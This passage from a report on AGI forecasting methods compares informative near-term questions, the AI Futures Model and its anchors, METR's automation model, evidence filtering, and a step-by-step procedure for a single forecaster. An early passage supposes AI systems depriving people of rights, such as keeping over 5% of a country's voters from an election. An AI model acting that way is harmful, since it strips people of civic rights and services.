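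McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The most informative was whether AI systems would deprive many people of rights or services, for example by keeping over 5% of a country's voters from taking part in an election. The superforecasters expected its answer to remove 3.6% of their uncertainty. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.7%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.3%, and one about human-machine intelligence parity scored 0.1%.

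The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the popular questions weren't meant to predict extinction. It also depends on eight people's predictions of their own later views, and they gave many of their answers in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, starting in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. The method also takes a lot of work, though a forecaster working alone could get much of the benefit by spending an afternoon on five questions.

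The scores don't apply to AGI dates, because someone could become much more worried about extinction after an AI disaster without expecting AGI any sooner. The procedure should still work for timelines, but McCaslin and colleagues didn't test it on them.

### Simulating one path from today to AGI

A causal model calculates the link between near-term results and AGI, which the forecaster supplies herself in the methods described so far. The AI Futures Model, for example, simulates AI research many times, varying the values its developers are unsure about. Because the dates of all milestones in a run come from the same simulated path, a measurement in 2026 can affect the forecast for 2035.

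The model's main inputs are the leading company's computing power and research staff over time, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. On each simulated path, AI first automates coding, which speeds up experiments. AI's research taste then improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and AI can do all AI research. After that, the model simulates AI improving itself without needing human researchers.

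The model needs an anchor, a measured trend used to set how capable AI must be to automate coding. When the AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025, it used METR's time horizon. The developers extended the trend, guessed which horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculated the effective compute required to reach it. The result depended heavily on the trend's shape. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives Kokotajlo's result as 2029 if each doubling is easier than the last and 2034 if all doublings are equally hard. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this assumption alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

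In August 2026 the developers added two anchors, coding uplift and the leading company's revenue. Extrapolating Kokotajlo's uplift estimates directly puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, but the full model uses them differently. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its coding component has three unknowns: how much AI speeds up coding today, how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, and how capable AI must be to do them all. Today's uplift determines the first. When the anchor is horizons or revenue, its trend determines the required capability. For the uplift anchor, the developers enter how fast uplift is growing, and the model calculates the required capability from that.

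The developers note that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI. If the ECI rose 15 points a year, revenue would keep growing tenfold annually, but they expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold growth as the present rate. They also have to guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

Each forecaster weights the three anchors, giving uplift the most weight, and the model mixes the results. The close agreement between the anchors is weaker support than it seems, because each forecaster chose the inputs for all three and the rest of the model is the same for each anchor. Kokotajlo did choose his inputs before seeing the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift calculation.

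The developers adjust the mixture's results to get their final forecasts. Halstead thought the model was overconfident in giving the Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he reduced these to 60% and 80%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, partly because he thinks a similar adjustment improved an earlier forecast. The group's older model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he chose 2030 instead.

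Mistakes in the structure of such a model can matter more than the data. When the group replaced its older model, Lifland's date for the superhuman coder, with every input at its median, became about five years later. Roughly two of those years came from assuming that early automation speeds up research less. Updated estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need for experiments added about one year each.

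A smaller model is easier to check. METR's has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. If f is the share of AI research that AI can do and C × A is effective compute, then

f/(1 − f) = (C × A/E)^v.

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v measures how quickly further gains turn into automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the left side by 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). For the range of v in METR's note, this factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. At the note's starting growth rate of thirteenfold a year, that much growth takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years, before allowing for faster research or slower computing growth.

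The model's median for 99% automation is 2032, and its author suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. AI did little AI research before 2025, so older data can't be used to check whether this model or the AI Futures Model handles automation correctly.

### Keeping only the paths that match the evidence

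In November, Lifland and colleagues filtered their simulations, keeping only the paths that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, a figure they had drawn from METR's report. They looked at when these paths reached a Superhuman AI Researcher and compared the result with several simpler calculations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only paths that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
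| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of research feedback | During 2027 |
| Growth in the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date, February 2027, because it allows further automation to speed up research, which several of the simpler methods leave out, and because the paths that pass the filter tend to start with better research taste. In the median case, AI's research taste already matches a typical human researcher's in September 2026. If that starting level is too high, the February 2027 date is too early.

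A single measurement shows how far AI has come but not how fast it is progressing. When Lifland and colleagues required a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the forecast dates moved later. Over those six months, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. The paths selected using the November figure alone were typically growing even faster.

To allow for the chance that METR's estimate is wrong, a forecaster can instead keep all the paths and give more weight to those that fit. Suppose matching paths have a 90% chance of producing a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and the others have a 15% chance. With strict filtering, the forecast is 90%. If METR's report makes the forecaster only 25% sure that the speed-up is real, it is

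0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 15% ≈ 34%.

At 60% sure, it would be 60%. The filter therefore matters less than how far she trusts the measurement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives reasons to trust it less. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment computation. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to calculate that if experiment computation had grown at twice its usual rate, capability would have improved 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more computing power. In that case AI would still be an indirect cause, but the direct speed-up would be smaller than 1.7. A filter set to the lower figure would probably give later dates.

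Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as fast as staff report. He calculates that if AI sped up labour sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of only 1.3 times. This probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Even so, the survey result makes staff reports of a twelvefold speed-up hard to believe.

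His most important objection for long-range forecasts concerns the last step, from AI research ability to AGI. METR's evidence is about AI research, but AGI also has to match experts in fields where data are scarce and success is hard to judge. The AI Futures Model converts research ability into general ability, but its developers call this conversion very rough. Filtering on Anthropic's pace can therefore make a forecast for automated AI researchers much better informed while leaving the gap between them and AGI almost as uncertain as before.

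### A procedure for one forecaster

A forecaster can combine the cheaper parts of these methods in a few hours.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the milestone, the dates and any assumption about pauses. Forecast AGI for each date, and for each later date if it has not arrived earlier. | Survey answers can differ by decades with the wording, but nobody has shown that this step improves AGI forecasts. |
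| 2. Extend measured trends one or two years ahead. | Tested on held-out data. Forecasters who expected the recent trend to weaken did badly in 2025 and 2026. |
| 3. For later years, average the hazards from the trend and a reference class, with less weight on the trend each year. | The arithmetic prevents false jumps. The weights are untested for AGI. |
| 4. Look for contradictions and the mistakes behind them, then spread out any gap that remains. | Equal weights guarantee a better total score. Forced consistency did not make language models more accurate. |
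| 5. Choose a few questions that resolve within three years, and write down the AGI forecast that would follow each answer. | Superforecasters expected such questions to be more informative about extinction. Nobody has yet checked whether they update as planned. |
| 6. Compare the result with a causal model and a simpler extrapolation, weighting simulated paths by how well they match the evidence. | The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario's near-term predictions. Nobody can yet score the AGI dates. |
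| 7. When an answer arrives, compare the new forecast with the one written down in step 5. | Untested for AGI timelines. |

Steps 5 and 7 would be the easiest to test soon. If a panel wrote down its planned changes now for questions that resolve by the end of 2027, then in early 2028 researchers could compare them with the actual changes, long before anyone knows which AGI dates were right.
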